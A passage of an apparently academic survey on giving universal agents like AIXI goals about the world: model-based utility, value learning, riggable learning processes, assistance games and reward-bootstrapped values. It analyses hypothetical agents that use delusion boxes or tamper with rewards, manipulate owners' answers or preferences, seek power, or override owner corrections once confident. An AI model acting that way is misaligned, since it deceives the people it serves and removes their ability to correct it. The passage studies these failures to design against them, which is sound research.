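In the other example, the utility depends on a variable that the agent never observes directly and must infer from two others. Hibbard proves that the agent won't use the box once it has learned the correct model. He argues that it is very likely, but not certain, to learn that model, because chance patterns in random data could support any of infinitely many wrong ones.

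Both examples favour Hibbard's view because the agent cannot affect the variable that matters and gets its utility from guessing correctly, which makes information directly valuable to it. Most goals that people care about involve changing something. An agent that wants John Smith to be healthy gains nothing from a false picture of him, but it will keep watching him only if this helps it to act. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world an agent with an accurate model has no further need to observe. He acknowledges that two examples are not a proof for a broad class of agents.

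In Hibbard's proof, the agent judges possible futures by the model it has already learned. This choice also matters, because if the agent judged each future by the model it would have by then, it might gain by arranging to learn a false model that assigned that future a higher utility. The two-step method would then have moved the opportunity for delusion from the agent's observations to its learning.

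### What the agent does before it has a model

The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has a world model to apply it to. Hibbard therefore gives the agent a temporary training utility function, which makes it explore and learn how its environment works. At some step *M*, the agent switches to its mature utility function, which expresses the intended goal. The designer can choose *M* from experience with similar agents, or the agent can switch when its predictions become accurate enough. In the real world, the agent should keep learning after the switch, so Hibbard suggests that the two functions might alternate.

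For a goal like survival, training reintroduces the risk that the robot breaks before it has learned what would break it. Its mature goal does not yet guide its actions, so it would still need innate supports like those Hutter proposed for a reward maximiser.

How much designers can specify in advance depends on what they know about the environment, and Hibbard considers three cases. If they know the environment completely, as in chess, they can build in the model and define utility directly in terms of it. If they know nothing, they cannot define a model-based utility function. He places the physical world between these extremes. Designers know that it contains people, buildings and businesses, but it is too complicated for them to program a complete model of it. They can instead write specifications that the agent matches to parts of the model it learns. A specification of a person might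 include a name, address, written description and photographs.

Hibbard agrees that his method will not work in arbitrary environments, which is a substantial concession for a theory of universal agents. He replies that ignorance of the environment is a problem for every kind of objective. A designer who relies on a reward assumes that the reward from the environment will accurately reflect what the agent should do, and Hibbard counts this as significant knowledge about the environment. The reply is good, but it supports Potapov and colleagues' complaint that a fixed objective makes an agent less universal. It also leaves open whether their example, survival, is among the goals that a designer knows enough to specify.

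The method has a practical advantage over AIXI, because a computer can calculate the utility in finite time if the model is of a suitable finite kind and the matching procedure always stops. No known algorithm finds the best possible model, so the agent would have to settle for a good one.

### Keeping every possible world in play

AIXI can also have a utility function about the world without first choosing a single model of it. The idea came out of an exchange on LessWrong, an online forum. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, the user Anja compared AIXI to someone who tries to make the bars on a screen as high as possible without connecting them to anything in the environment. She proposed replacing reward with a utility function over the whole history of actions and observations. In December 2012, Alex Mennen replied in *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions* that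 such a function still depends only on what the agent can see and do. It could penalise actions that look like tampering, but the agent would exploit any flaw in the penalty.

Mennen's alternative is to let utility depend on the program that generates the world. This program and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens, including what the agent never perceives. With *u* for utility and the other symbols as in Hutter's definition of AIXI, the formula becomes:

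$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}\;\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1..o_m}u(q,a_1..a_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

In Hutter's version, the total reward is outside the last sum, so two programs that produce the same percepts always count as equally good. Here the utility is inside that sum, so it can differ between such programs. One program might contain a robot with working limbs, and another a broken robot whose delusion box shows working limbs. The agent cannot tell which program it is in, but it can prefer plans that make the first more likely.

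Mennen thought that this removed the danger of delusion. Anja objected that somebody still has to specify which combinations of programs and actions involve a delusion box, so that the utility function can score them correctly. Mennen answered that AIXI considers both a program and others that produce the same output while doing something else in the background. His answer is about prediction, but Anja's objection is about evaluation. To score a program, the utility function must identify the robot in it, and the program may be any computer program, written in terms that no designer foresaw.

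Anja also observed that Mennen's formula is a special case of her own. After a correction to the weights, they agreed that the utility of a history can be defined as the average utility of all the programs consistent with it. A utility function over histories can therefore express a goal about the hidden state of the world, if somebody can supply the right function.

Wyeth and Hutter have since treated such functions rigorously, partly out of concern for safety. They consider it arguable that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards the creators chose, and they suggest that a utility function users can specify may be desirable. Their definition covers earlier proposals by Mennen, Hibbard and Orseau.

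The definition requires a condition on the utility function, because some functions have no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that can press a button once for a utility of 1 − 1/*t*, where *t* is the step at which it presses. Pressing at step 100 gives 0.99, and at step 1,000 it gives 0.999. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. Mennen had found essentially the same example and ruled it out with a similar condition.

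Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function. A utility function is continuous if, for any endless history and any margin, there is a step after which nothing that happens can change the utility by more than that margin. For example, a robot's utility function is continuous if its first working day counts for 1/2, its second for 1/4 and so on. A function that gives 1 if the robot works forever and 0 if it ever breaks down is not continuous, because a breakdown could lower the utility from 1 to 0 at any time. The theorem therefore does not guarantee an optimal policy for that function.

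The theorem shows that an agent with such a function is well defined, but it does not help a designer choose one. A function that counts camera images of moving limbs, with less weight on later images, also meets the theorem's condition, yet an agent that maximises it still has a strong incentive to use a delusion box.

### When the specification does not match

All these proposals require the designer to describe something in a model that does not exist yet. Hibbard says the description may fail. In his example of a variable that the agent does not observe, the learned model might contain no such variable, or several. If nothing matches, the agent either fails or keeps learning in case a match appears later.

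A wrong match would be worse, since the agent would then pursue the wrong thing competently. Suppose a designer uses a thousand photographs to specify a working robot. The photographs fit the robot's body, but they also fit its camera's image of itself in a mirror. If the agent matches the specification to the image, a false picture satisfies its goal, and it again has a reason to use the delusion box. Cohen and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in rewards, where the evidence about the goal fits both the thing itself and a signal of it. The two-step method solves the problem only if the procedure matches the specification to the thing itself. Hibbard assumes that suitable procedures exist and does not describe how they would work.

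He has some grounds for optimism. People seem to manage this kind of matching. A child learns a model of the world and attaches strong feelings to one part of it, its mother, and most people do not confuse their mother with a photograph of her. The designers of an advanced agent would also know a great deal about the physical world, and could combine many kinds of description so that very few things fit them all. But the human example shows only that some mechanism can do the matching, not that a designer could write one down, and evolution had many generations to eliminate the failures.

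If the matching works, the view can address Potapov and colleagues' doubt that a lone agent could predict its own death. A robot that had watched other machines break could have "broken" as a state in its model and predict that a fall would put its own body into that state. It could do this only if its model included its own body and hardware. Hibbard says such a self-model would be useful, but his formal framework does not include one.

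The view also allows some refinement of the goal. Hibbard expects an agent to go on learning after it matures, so the part of the model that a specification matches may change. An agent that at first treats "healthy" as the absence of fever could later match it to something closer to what doctors mean, without any change to the specification. A more radical change of concepts might leave the old specification with nothing to match. But this kind of refinement can only improve the agent's understanding of what the designer wrote. If the specification of a working robot includes limbs and a battery but not memory, a robot with a better model will know exactly what it would lose if its memory were erased, but its utility function will give that loss no weight.

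## The view that the agent should learn an unknown goal by a fixed rule

The robot whose specification left out its memory could not discover the omission, because its designer had fixed its utility function before switching it on. On a third view, the designer should leave the content of the goal open and fix only the rule that determines what counts as evidence about it. The agent starts out uncertain which utility function is right and learns about this from evidence, much as it learns about its surroundings.

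### Dewey's value learner

This design comes from Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey argued that reinforcement learners far more intelligent than people would often pursue goals that conflict with ours, because maximising reward is not a human goal. His alternative, the value learner, can learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function, as long as its designer gives it an idea of what would count as evidence about that function.

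The designer supplies a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule that gives the probability of each candidate for any history. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected utility, averaging over both what might happen and which candidate might be right. In slightly simplified notation, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, write the value of a policy *π* for an agent of this kind as

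$$V(\pi)=\sum_{h}P(h\mid\pi)\sum_{u}P(u\mid h)\,u(h)$$

Here *h* is a complete history, from the first cycle to the last, and *u* is a candidate from the pool. The term *u*(*h*) is the candidate's score for the history, *P*(*u* | *h*) is the probability that the candidate is the right one given the whole history, and *P*(*h* | *π*) is the probability of the history if the agent follows *π*.

The agent learns about its goal only through *P*(*u* | *h*), a rule that never changes. A robot may begin with no idea whether "working order" includes its memory and end up almost certain that it does, but its designer decided in advance what evidence would convince it. The designer must also include the right candidate in the pool, since no evidence can lead the agent to a goal outside it. The pool can be very large, because the agent only needs to estimate the weighted sum and does not have to store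 each candidate separately.

Suppose the robot's owner has told it to keep itself in working order, which could mean keeping its limbs sound or keeping its memory intact. The robot considers the two equally likely and has time to work on only one. It scores 10 for working on its limbs if that is the right goal, 2 for working on its memory if that is the right goal, and 0 for working on the wrong one. With no further evidence, it does best to work on its limbs, which scores 5 on average. If it first asks its owner and gets a reliable answer, it will score 10 half the time and 2 half the time, so it asks because the average rises to 6.

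The robot asks only because the formula weighs each candidate by the evidence the robot will have at the end. If it used its present probabilities instead, it would value work on its limbs at 5 and work on its memory at 1, even though it would later work on whichever the owner named. Asking would then be worth 3 and not asking 5, so the robot would not ask. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, illustrates the same mistake with an agent that is unsure whether it should bake people cakes or kill them. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it expects 1 from asking and 1.5 from not asking, so it kills three people without checking. Armstrong warns that the mistake is obvious in such a small example but easy to make without realising it.

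A value learner that avoids this mistake wants information for the ordinary reason that it leads to better decisions. Decision theorists have long known that free evidence about facts cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a value-of-information theorem for refinements of an agent's values, which standard decision theory treats as fixed. Armstrong points out the corollary that a value learner unable to affect the world would not care whether it learned its goal.

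### What counts as evidence

Dewey's definition works with many rules of evidence, and later researchers have tried to supply one. A designer could give the agent labelled examples of good and bad outcomes. Soares discusses the open problems with this method in *The Value Learning Problem*. In 2016, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter proposed value reinforcement learning, in which the agent uses the reward signal as evidence about a utility function instead of trying to maximise the reward. Their aim was to avoid reward tampering, or "wireheading". If the owner sends a reward whenever the robot's limbs are sound, each reward makes it more likely that sound limbs are the right goal. A reward that the robot sends itself should not count as evidence, because the robot already knows why the reward arrived.

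In an assistance game, a robot uses what a human does as evidence of the human's goal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced these games in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes the standard form. The human and the robot take turns and receive the same payoff, which depends on a goal that only the human knows. After the human acts, the robot updates its probabilities for the candidate goals and then acts. Because its payoff depends on the human's goal, the robot has a reason to pay attention to anything that reveals that goal, including an objection to what it is doing.

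In these games the human is also a player, whereas earlier methods inferred a goal by watching an expert work alone. In the best solutions, the human chooses moves partly to teach the robot, and the robot interprets them accordingly. Finding these solutions is usually intractable, because the robot has to plan over every belief it might come to hold. Lazarski and Fisac identify a class of games in which one well-chosen human move reveals the goal, which makes the full game easy to solve. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated interactions and gives efficient algorithms by which the human and the assistant can each learn a near-optimal policy. Both results concern computation and still assume that the human has a definite goal to communicate.

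*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions that assumption. If some human values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, the "true utility function" that the robot is trying to estimate does not exist. An agent can be uncertain which utility function a person has without allowing for the possibility that the person has none. The reward hypothesis had the same difficulty with justice and mercy, but it may be worse here. An agent with a fixed reward pursues a goal that may be crude, whereas a value learner could become increasingly confident in its estimate of something that does not exist. A defender could add candidate utility functions that represent compromises between the values, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as evidence for one compromise over another.

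The scores for the goals in the pool also need a common scale. In the limbs and memory example, the robot could score 10 for limbs or 2 for memory. If the designer had multiplied all the memory scores by ten, the robot could have scored 20 for memory, and with no further evidence it would have worked on its memory instead. A person's behaviour might show which of the two goals they have, but it will not show how success at one goal, if that is the right one, compares with success at the other, if that is.

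### Steering the answer

The main objection to value learning is that an agent that acts while it learns can influence what it learns. The robot in the example would score much better if its owner said "limbs". Like a reward maximiser, it could bribe or threaten people, but Armstrong also lists subtler methods, such as questioning people when they are tired, choosing whom to ask and using leading questions.

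Whether the robot would want to steer the owner's answer depends on the rule of evidence. If the rule is that the right goal is whatever the owner answers, the robot can make limbs the right goal by getting the owner to say "limbs". It then scores 10 for certain, which beats the 6 it expects from an honest question, so it steers. If the right goal is instead what the owner had in mind before the robot asked, a steered answer cannot change that goal or give the robot any information about it. The robot would still be at 50:50 and would score 5 on average by working on its limbs, so it asks honestly and expects 6.

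According to a LessWrong post, *value learners and wireheading*, Dewey himself noted that an agent cannot deliberately raise the probability of one of the utility functions if the probabilities are well behaved. Armstrong states that, for this to hold, a rational observer's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities it might hold after an observation. If the robot asks without steering the answer, its probability for "limbs" will move to 0 or 1 with equal chances, so the average remains one half. Armstrong applies the same requirement to values under the name "conservation of expected ethics", which means that no action may change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct. A rule that accepts steered answers breaks this condition, because the robot knows in advance that its probability will rise to 1.

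However, an agent can meet this condition and still manipulate its goal. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and its goal is to make its own side win. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the two goals, so that it wants black to win if it plays white, and white to win if it plays black. Each goal has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the goals and then deliberately loses.

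Armstrong had described a similar problem in 2015 and strengthened his condition to deal with it. The stronger condition requires the expected probability of each utility function to remain the same given any particular fact, as well as overall. The chess agent does not meet this condition, because if the coin comes up heads, swapping changes the probability that it should want white to win from 1 to 0. Armstrong was not sure how to build an agent that meets the stronger condition, or whether the condition was too strong to be useful. He therefore also described a simpler design that makes the agent indifferent to changes in its goal.

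### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues turned these ideas into two definitions. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right goal depends only on the environment, so that the agent's history merely helps it work out which environment it is in. In symbols, there must be a rule *η* that assigns probabilities to goals in each environment *μ*, such that for every complete history

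$$P(u\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(u\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

A learning process is unriggable if the agent's policy does not change the probability-weighted average of the utility functions it might learn, and riggable otherwise. The rule that the owner's answer settles the goal is riggable. The process in the chess example is unriggable, but the agent can still influence it. A rule that bases the goal on what the owner had in mind beforehand is uninfluenceable.

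Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The main theorem is a partial converse. For any unriggable process, one can enlarge the set of environments and find an uninfluenceable process with the same average utility function after every history, and therefore the same best behaviour. However, the equivalent process may have strange goals. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a child who wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor and will accept the answer of whichever parent it asks. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable. But in the equivalent uninfluenceable process, the child's goal when both parents favour banking is one and a half times the banker's utility minus half the doctor's. Nobody would have chosen that goal, so the theorem does not show that every unriggable process learns what its designer intended.

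A second theorem shows how badly a riggable process can go wrong. Suppose that banking is worth 10 and medicine 1, and that the child knows its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". Asking the mother lowers the score by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because it then scores 9 instead of 1, although asking the father would have scored higher by the standards of either career. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an unriggable process never leads to it, and that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its goals (one that preserves weighted averages) would lead to it.

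They also tested the example in a small simulation. The agent starts in a grid of twelve squares, with money one step to the north and a stethoscope one step to the south. Its father is one step to the west and its mother two steps to the east. Reaching the money adds 10 to a banker's score, reaching the stethoscope adds 1 to a doctor's, and each step subtracts 0.1. The standard agent adopts the goal named by the first parent it asks, and stays undecided if it asks neither. The other agent, which they call counterfactual, treats whatever goal its mother would name if it went straight to her as the right one, whether or not it does. The table gives each agent's scores under its best policy, with the actual scores judged by the mother's answer.

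| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own estimate | Standard agent, actual | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer from both, but unknown which | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When its mother is certain to say "banker", the standard agent walks over to hear her say it before collecting the money, while the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. When both parents are certain to say "doctor", the standard agent avoids them, because it values the money at 5, half of 10, as long as it does not ask. In the third case, it asks its father because he is closer, and it gets the wrong answer whenever the parents disagree. It behaves as intended only when they always agree. Armstrong and colleagues built this world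 to produce such behavior, so the results show that the behavior is possible but not how common it would be in practice.

The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions for an agent whose goal is stated in a message in an envelope. If the agent must follow the message that somebody will put there in an hour, it can write the message itself. It cannot interfere if it must follow the message that was there an hour ago. Nor can it interfere if it must follow the message that would have been there in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, because what it writes now is not evidence of what that message would have been.

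These guarantees require a lot of work from the designer. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so making one uninfluenceable requires rigorous preparation. If the rule is to ask a parent, somebody must first define "asking" and "parent". Potapov and colleagues complained that a designer has to state a good objective before the agent has the concepts for it. With a fixed learning rule, the designer still has to specify in advance what counts as evidence about the goal, though "what my owner meant" may be easier to specify than everything the owner meant.

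### When the agent thinks it has learned enough

A value learner defers to people because they have information it lacks, which suggests that it will stop deferring when it has enough information. To see this in the limbs and memory example, let *p* be the robot's probability that limbs are the right goal, and suppose that asking now lowers the robot's utility by 0.1. If the robot leans towards its limbs, its expected utility is 10*p* if it doesn't ask and 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) − 0.1 if it does. Asking is worthwhile only if 2(1 − *p*) is more than 0.1, so the robot stops asking once it is more than 95% sure.

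It may also overrule an instruction. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that limbs are the right goal when its owner tells it to work on its memory, and that under its rule of evidence, such instructions are right 90% of the time. The probability that memory is the right goal rises from 1% to only about 8%. The robot expects about 9.2 from continuing with its limbs and less than 0.2 from obeying, so it ignores the instruction.

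A defender can reply that this is how a good assistant should behave. If the robot really is 92% likely to be right about what its owner wants, the owner is better off when it ignores a mistaken instruction. The reply is correct if the pool contains the right goal and the rule of evidence is accurate. But people want to be able to correct a machine mainly in case its designer got something wrong, and the robot's confidence is then no guide to whether it is right. If the pool leaves out what the owner wants, the robot may become nearly certain of the best remaining candidate and then treat the owner's protests as noise.

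Keeping the robot permanently uncertain would make it defer for longer, but this is hard to combine with learning, because a rule that never lets the robot become confident also stops it from using good evidence.

Lazarski and Fisac show that the problem can arise in a very small assistance game, even when the pool contains the right goal. A human and a robot take turns to build one of two four-block shapes. After each has placed one block, the robot must work out from the human's next move which shape to complete. For the shape that the human wants, the next block has to go on the side. For the other shape, it can go on the side or on top. If the robot assumes that the human moves as they would if working alone, a block on the side is certain under the first shape and has an even chance under the second. With a starting probability of *b* for the right shape, the robot's probability after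 seeing a block on the side can rise to at most

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If *b* is 0.3, this comes to about 0.46, so the robot still finishes the wrong shape. Putting the block on top would be even stronger evidence for the wrong shape. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, no block the human places will stop it, however rational the robot assumes the human to be.

Their remedy is to have the robot assume that the human knows it is watching and chooses moves to inform it. Someone who wanted the other shape would then put the block on top, because that move is unambiguous, so a block on the side must mean the first shape. Whatever the robot believed at the start, the human can now get either shape. The remedy depends on people signalling in this way. A person who wants the other shape but puts the block on the side without thinking about the robot will get the wrong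 one. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge that earlier work raised a similar concern, but reply that people still have more control over the outcome because the robot is more responsive to what they do.

### People whose preferences the agent changes

An uninfluenceable process needs a fact about the right goal that the agent cannot affect. A message in an envelope can provide one, but a person's preferences may not. If the robot lives with its owner for years, the owner may come to rely on its memory of family events and care far more about that memory than before. The robot caused this change, perhaps by being useful, or perhaps by cultivating the owner's dependence because memory had become easy for it to protect. A 2024 paper by Micah Carroll and colleagues examines preferences that an AI system itself changes. *The Specification Trap* makes the related point that goals inferred from people's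 behaviour may no longer apply once the agent has altered the circumstances in which they behaved that way.

Under the counterfactual method, the robot serves the preferences its owner would have had if nobody had switched it on. The robot then gains nothing from manipulating its owner, but it must also disregard anything the owner has come to value by living with it, including a better understanding of what "working order" should mean. If the robot instead serves the owner's preferences as they develop, it can take account of that understanding, but it again has a reason to encourage preferences that are easy to satisfy. A designer could try to distinguish changes that come from honest conversation from those that come from manipulation, but this distinction would have to be part of the rule of evidence, so the designer would have to draw it before the robot and its owner had ever spoken.

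## The view that rewards should only start the learning of values

Parents praise and scold a small child, and in time the child comes to care about some of the things they praised, even when nobody is watching. In *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, Potapov and Rodionov propose raising a universal agent in a similar way. They hold that value lies in states of the world, not in rewards. A newborn agent needs rewards because it has nothing else to go by, but it should use them to learn which states are worth reaching, and then care about those states for their own sake.

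This reverses the usual order in reinforcement learning. The standard textbook, by Sutton and Andrew Barto, treats values as estimates of future reward, which an agent makes only to get more reward. For Potapov and Rodionov, "the only purpose of the reward function is to bootstrap value learning".

Since built-in pain and pleasure do not reliably keep an agent alive, adults who know better must supply further rewards during its life. They could use a separate reward channel, or the agent could be built to read approval in their emotions. However, an agent that maximises approval may force people to smile. The agent must therefore use the rewards to learn values that no longer depend on them.

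Potapov and Rodionov's agent attaches values to whatever states it has learned to recognise. Unlike the designer of a value learner, they supply no list of candidate goals.

### Attaching values to learned states

AIXI has no such states, since nothing in the programs it considers is marked as a charger or a person. A single percept is a poor substitute, because a picture of the charger looks the same whether or not the power is on. Several percepts in a row contain more information, but there are so many possible sequences that the agent will never see most of them.

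The agent therefore has to group its experiences. Potapov and Rodionov have it look for a representation, a program *S* that can rebuild any stretch of experience *x*ᵢ from a short description *q*ᵢ. The best representation makes the total length of the program and the descriptions as small as possible:

$$\min_{S}\;\Big[\ell(S)+\sum_i \ell(q_i)\Big]\qquad\text{where}\qquad U(S\,q_i)=x_i$$

Suppose a robot has stored 1,000 stretches of experience, and describing each on its own takes 500 bits, for a total of 500,000. A representation that captures what rooms and chargers look like might take 20,000 bits and reduce each description to 100 bits, bringing the total to 120,000. The short descriptions, which might amount to "at the charger, battery low", are the generalised states to which the agent attaches values.

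At first the agent maximises reward. For each state, it estimates the largest total reward it can expect from there. It stores these estimates and treats them as values. It can then choose actions by the stored values alone or add them to the rewards it still receives.

The agent will later find better representations, but if it replaces the old one, it loses the states its values were attached to. Potapov and Rodionov therefore keep the old representation and build a new level on top of it. The agent treats its sequence of state descriptions as new data and looks for patterns in it. One level might contain "battery low" and "far from the charger", and the next might contain "a trip planned without enough power to get home". The agent then plans at the highest level, while the values at the lower levels stay fixed.

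The robot's teachers can then use its lower values to teach the higher ones. If the robot plans its trips badly, they can arrange for bad trips to end in states it already dislikes. Potapov and Rodionov compare this to the way parents appeal to what a child already cares about. They say nobody can prove theoretically that the method is safe, but they prefer it to permanent rewards, which the agent might seize, and to attaching values by hand to a finished world model.

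### Why the two kinds of learning should go together

Potapov and Rodionov reject Hibbard's division of the agent's life into a training stage and a mature stage, because the world model is never finished. New people, whose values the agent does not know, will be born after training ends. Hibbard's suggestion that the two stages might alternate partly answers this objection.

They also think that Hibbard asks for too much safety too early. An infant agent cannot plan to seize power if its world model contains nothing that corresponds to power, so its values need only keep pace with its abilities. This is plausible for dangers that require planning, but a robot can fall off a cliff without any concept of a cliff. The argument also assumes that values and abilities will grow at the same rate. An agent could learn how to deceive people from a few books, long before its teachers taught it to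 be honest.

### The experiment with a penalty that disappears

Potapov and Rodionov tested part of the idea in small artificial environments. The agent starts from a single state, passes through ten levels of five states each, then returns to the start. Each step gives an ordinary reward between 0 and 1, drawn at random when the environment is created. One state on the last level is dangerous. The ordinary rewards don't reflect this, but during the first stage the agent also receives a "social" penalty of −100 for the action it takes there.

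At the end of the first stage, the experimenters redraw all the ordinary rewards, so the agent has to explore again. One agent continues to receive the penalty. Another loses it and learns from the ordinary rewards alone. A third also loses it but keeps a copy, *Q*′, of the values that it learned in the first stage. Its learning rule is

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+(1-\gamma)\gamma_m Q'(s,a)+\gamma Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

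Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent expects after taking action *a* in state *s*, and *s*′ and *a*′ are the next state and action. The rule moves this estimate a fraction *α* of the way towards the latest evidence. The term with *Q*′ is new and acts as an extra reward from inside the agent. The factor (1 − *γ*) converts a total over the future into an amount for one step. For example, if the discount *γ* is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10, and multiplying by 0.1 gives 1 again. The factor *γ*ₘ sets the weight of the old lesson relative to the new rewards.

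There were three kinds of environment. In the first, each action always led to the same state. In the second, each action led to one of two states with random probabilities, and in the third, to one of two neighbouring states with equal probability. The average reward in the table includes the penalty even for the agents that no longer received it.

| Environment | Measure | Penalty kept | Penalty removed | Penalty removed, old values stored |
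|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed outcomes | Bad states | 2.1% | 30.2% | 2.1% |
| | Average reward | 0.48 | 0.0 | 0.43 |
| Random outcomes | Bad states | 9.2% | 78.4% | 8.9% |
| | Average reward | 0.073 | −1.14 | 0.076 |
| Neighbouring outcomes | Bad states | 3.1% | 60.0% | 2.1% |
| | Average reward | 0.16 | −0.85 | 0.17 |

The agent with stored values did about as well as the agent that was still being penalised. The percentages are harder to interpret. They cannot be the share of rounds in which the agent took the bad action, because a penalty of 100 in 78.4% of eleven-step rounds would bring the average reward below −6, and the reported average is −1.14. But the percentages and the average rewards rank the agents in the same order, and an agent that keeps the lesson does much better than one that forgets it.

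The lesson was very easy to keep. The experimenters gave the agent its states, so it never had to do what is distinctive in the proposal, which is to form a concept of danger and carry a value from one level of representation to the next. The dangerous state stayed in the same place, the agent could not tamper with its rewards, and it survived every visit. The experiment is therefore like a protected childhood in which a parent scolds a child at the edge of a cliff, and it shows that the child can still avoid the edge after the parent has gone.

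### Learning values from other agents

Teachers cannot supervise a machine forever, so Potapov and Rodionov also want it to work out other agents' values. AIXI can model a person as accurately as anything else, but it has no way to adopt the person's values. Potapov and Rodionov propose a representation that divides the environment into other agents, each with its own goal, and everything else. This makes models that contain agents shorter and therefore more probable. They call the preference for such models an "ethical bias". AIXI is the special case with no other agents.

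The first experiment tested whether an agent could detect another agent by comparing the lengths of two descriptions of its history, one with a second agent and one without. Suppose a robot finds a door open on half of all mornings. If it treats this as chance, it needs one bit to record each morning. If a model of its owner takes 300 bits and predicts the door exactly, the description with the model becomes the shorter one after 300 mornings. In the experiment, the description with a second agent was longer at first and became much shorter later. However, the experimenters supplied the correct model of the second agent and compared it with a model that had no second agent, so the learner did not have to find the correct model among thousands of wrong ones.

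The first agent then had to work out what the second one wanted. It repeated the same action in a given state for a while, counted how often that state came up, and then tried another action. It inferred that the second agent preferred the action after which the state came up more often. A robot could learn this way that its owner likes biscuits, because the owner comes to the kitchen more often in weeks when the robot hands them out. The second agent earned almost as much when the first used these estimates as when the first received the second agent's rewards directly, and earned least when the first pursued only its own rewards.

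The method depends on the second agent being able to return to the states it likes. It also detects what attracts someone, which may differ from what is good for them. An owner trying to give up biscuits, for example, might still visit the kitchen as often as before. Potapov and Rodionov assume at this stage that the other agents already have good values, and they leave open how to combine the values of agents that disagree. They also ask whether the universe might be best described as an agent. If so, a universally empathic machine would adopt the universe's goals, whatever they were.

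Some empathy might arise without a special representation. Conjecture's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), a post from an AI safety company, notes that an animal cannot experience every state to find out how rewarding it is, so it has to learn to predict reward from a limited number of cases. If its world model represents "I am in pain" and "another animal is in pain" in similar ways, its prediction for one may carry over to the other. The post cites experiments in which rats refused to pull a lever for food if this gave another rat a painful shock. It also says the argument does not apply to AIXI, which can look up the utility of any state and so does not need to generalise.

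Conjecture describes the argument as "pretty speculative", and a machine in a data centre may represent its own states very differently from human ones. On this account, empathy begins as a mistake, because another animal's pain does not hurt the observer. An agent that kept comparing its predictions with its own rewards might correct the mistake and lose the empathy. To keep it, the agent would have to stop learning from reward at the right moment, like the agent in the first experiment.

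### Reward as a cause of values

Later writers have argued that reward already works this way in brains and in many artificial learners. The best-known version comes from the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, who, as *Two notions of a goal* notes, has argued that reward is not the optimisation target. Suppose a robot's owner presses a reward button whenever the robot plugs itself in. On this view, each press strengthens whatever in the robot led to that action, such as recognising the charger and moving towards it. Thoughts about the button played no part, so the presses do not strengthen them. When the robot later discovers how the button works, it will judge whether to seize the button by what it cares about by then, which may be chargers.

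This claim is about agents whose way of deciding is a product of past rewards. It does not apply to AIXI, which Potapov and Rodionov had to modify to get a similar effect. Turner has also become less confident in the claim. By 2025 he thought reward-seeking was more likely than he had believed in 2022, partly because a language model is trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. Reward can then strengthen thoughts about reward, along with others.

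Turner and Quintin Pope developed the idea into shard theory, an account of how human values form. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The brain's reward system responds, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a "shard", a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations involving friendship. On this theory, a person's values are a collection of shards.

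In both accounts, a crude reward can produce values about friends or chargers that nobody could have written into the reward itself. Potapov and Rodionov's agent maximises the sum of its stored values and rewards, so it still has a single objective at any moment, whereas a shard influences decisions only in certain contexts. The shard account fits Potapov and colleagues' picture of natural intelligence, since a person can avoid fires, cliffs and rotten food without having survival as an overall aim. It fits the abstract fear of death less well, and critics have complained that shard theory explains too little about how a coherent goal could grow out of many separate influences.

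An agent could go further and set its own targets. A robot might decide to reach a high shelf, practise until it succeeds, and then choose something harder. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent aims for from the measure of success it uses to learn to aim for them. It points out that people are born with very few targets and learn the rest from feedback. A robot that invents its own targets still needs some measure of which ones are worth having. If its designer fixes that measure, perhaps as a form of curiosity, the objective is still fixed and only the targets change. Potapov and Rodionov warn that even curiosity can give an agent a reason to acquire resources or protect its reward channel. If the measure instead comes from values the agent has learned, its targets will be no better than those values.

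### When the learning should stop

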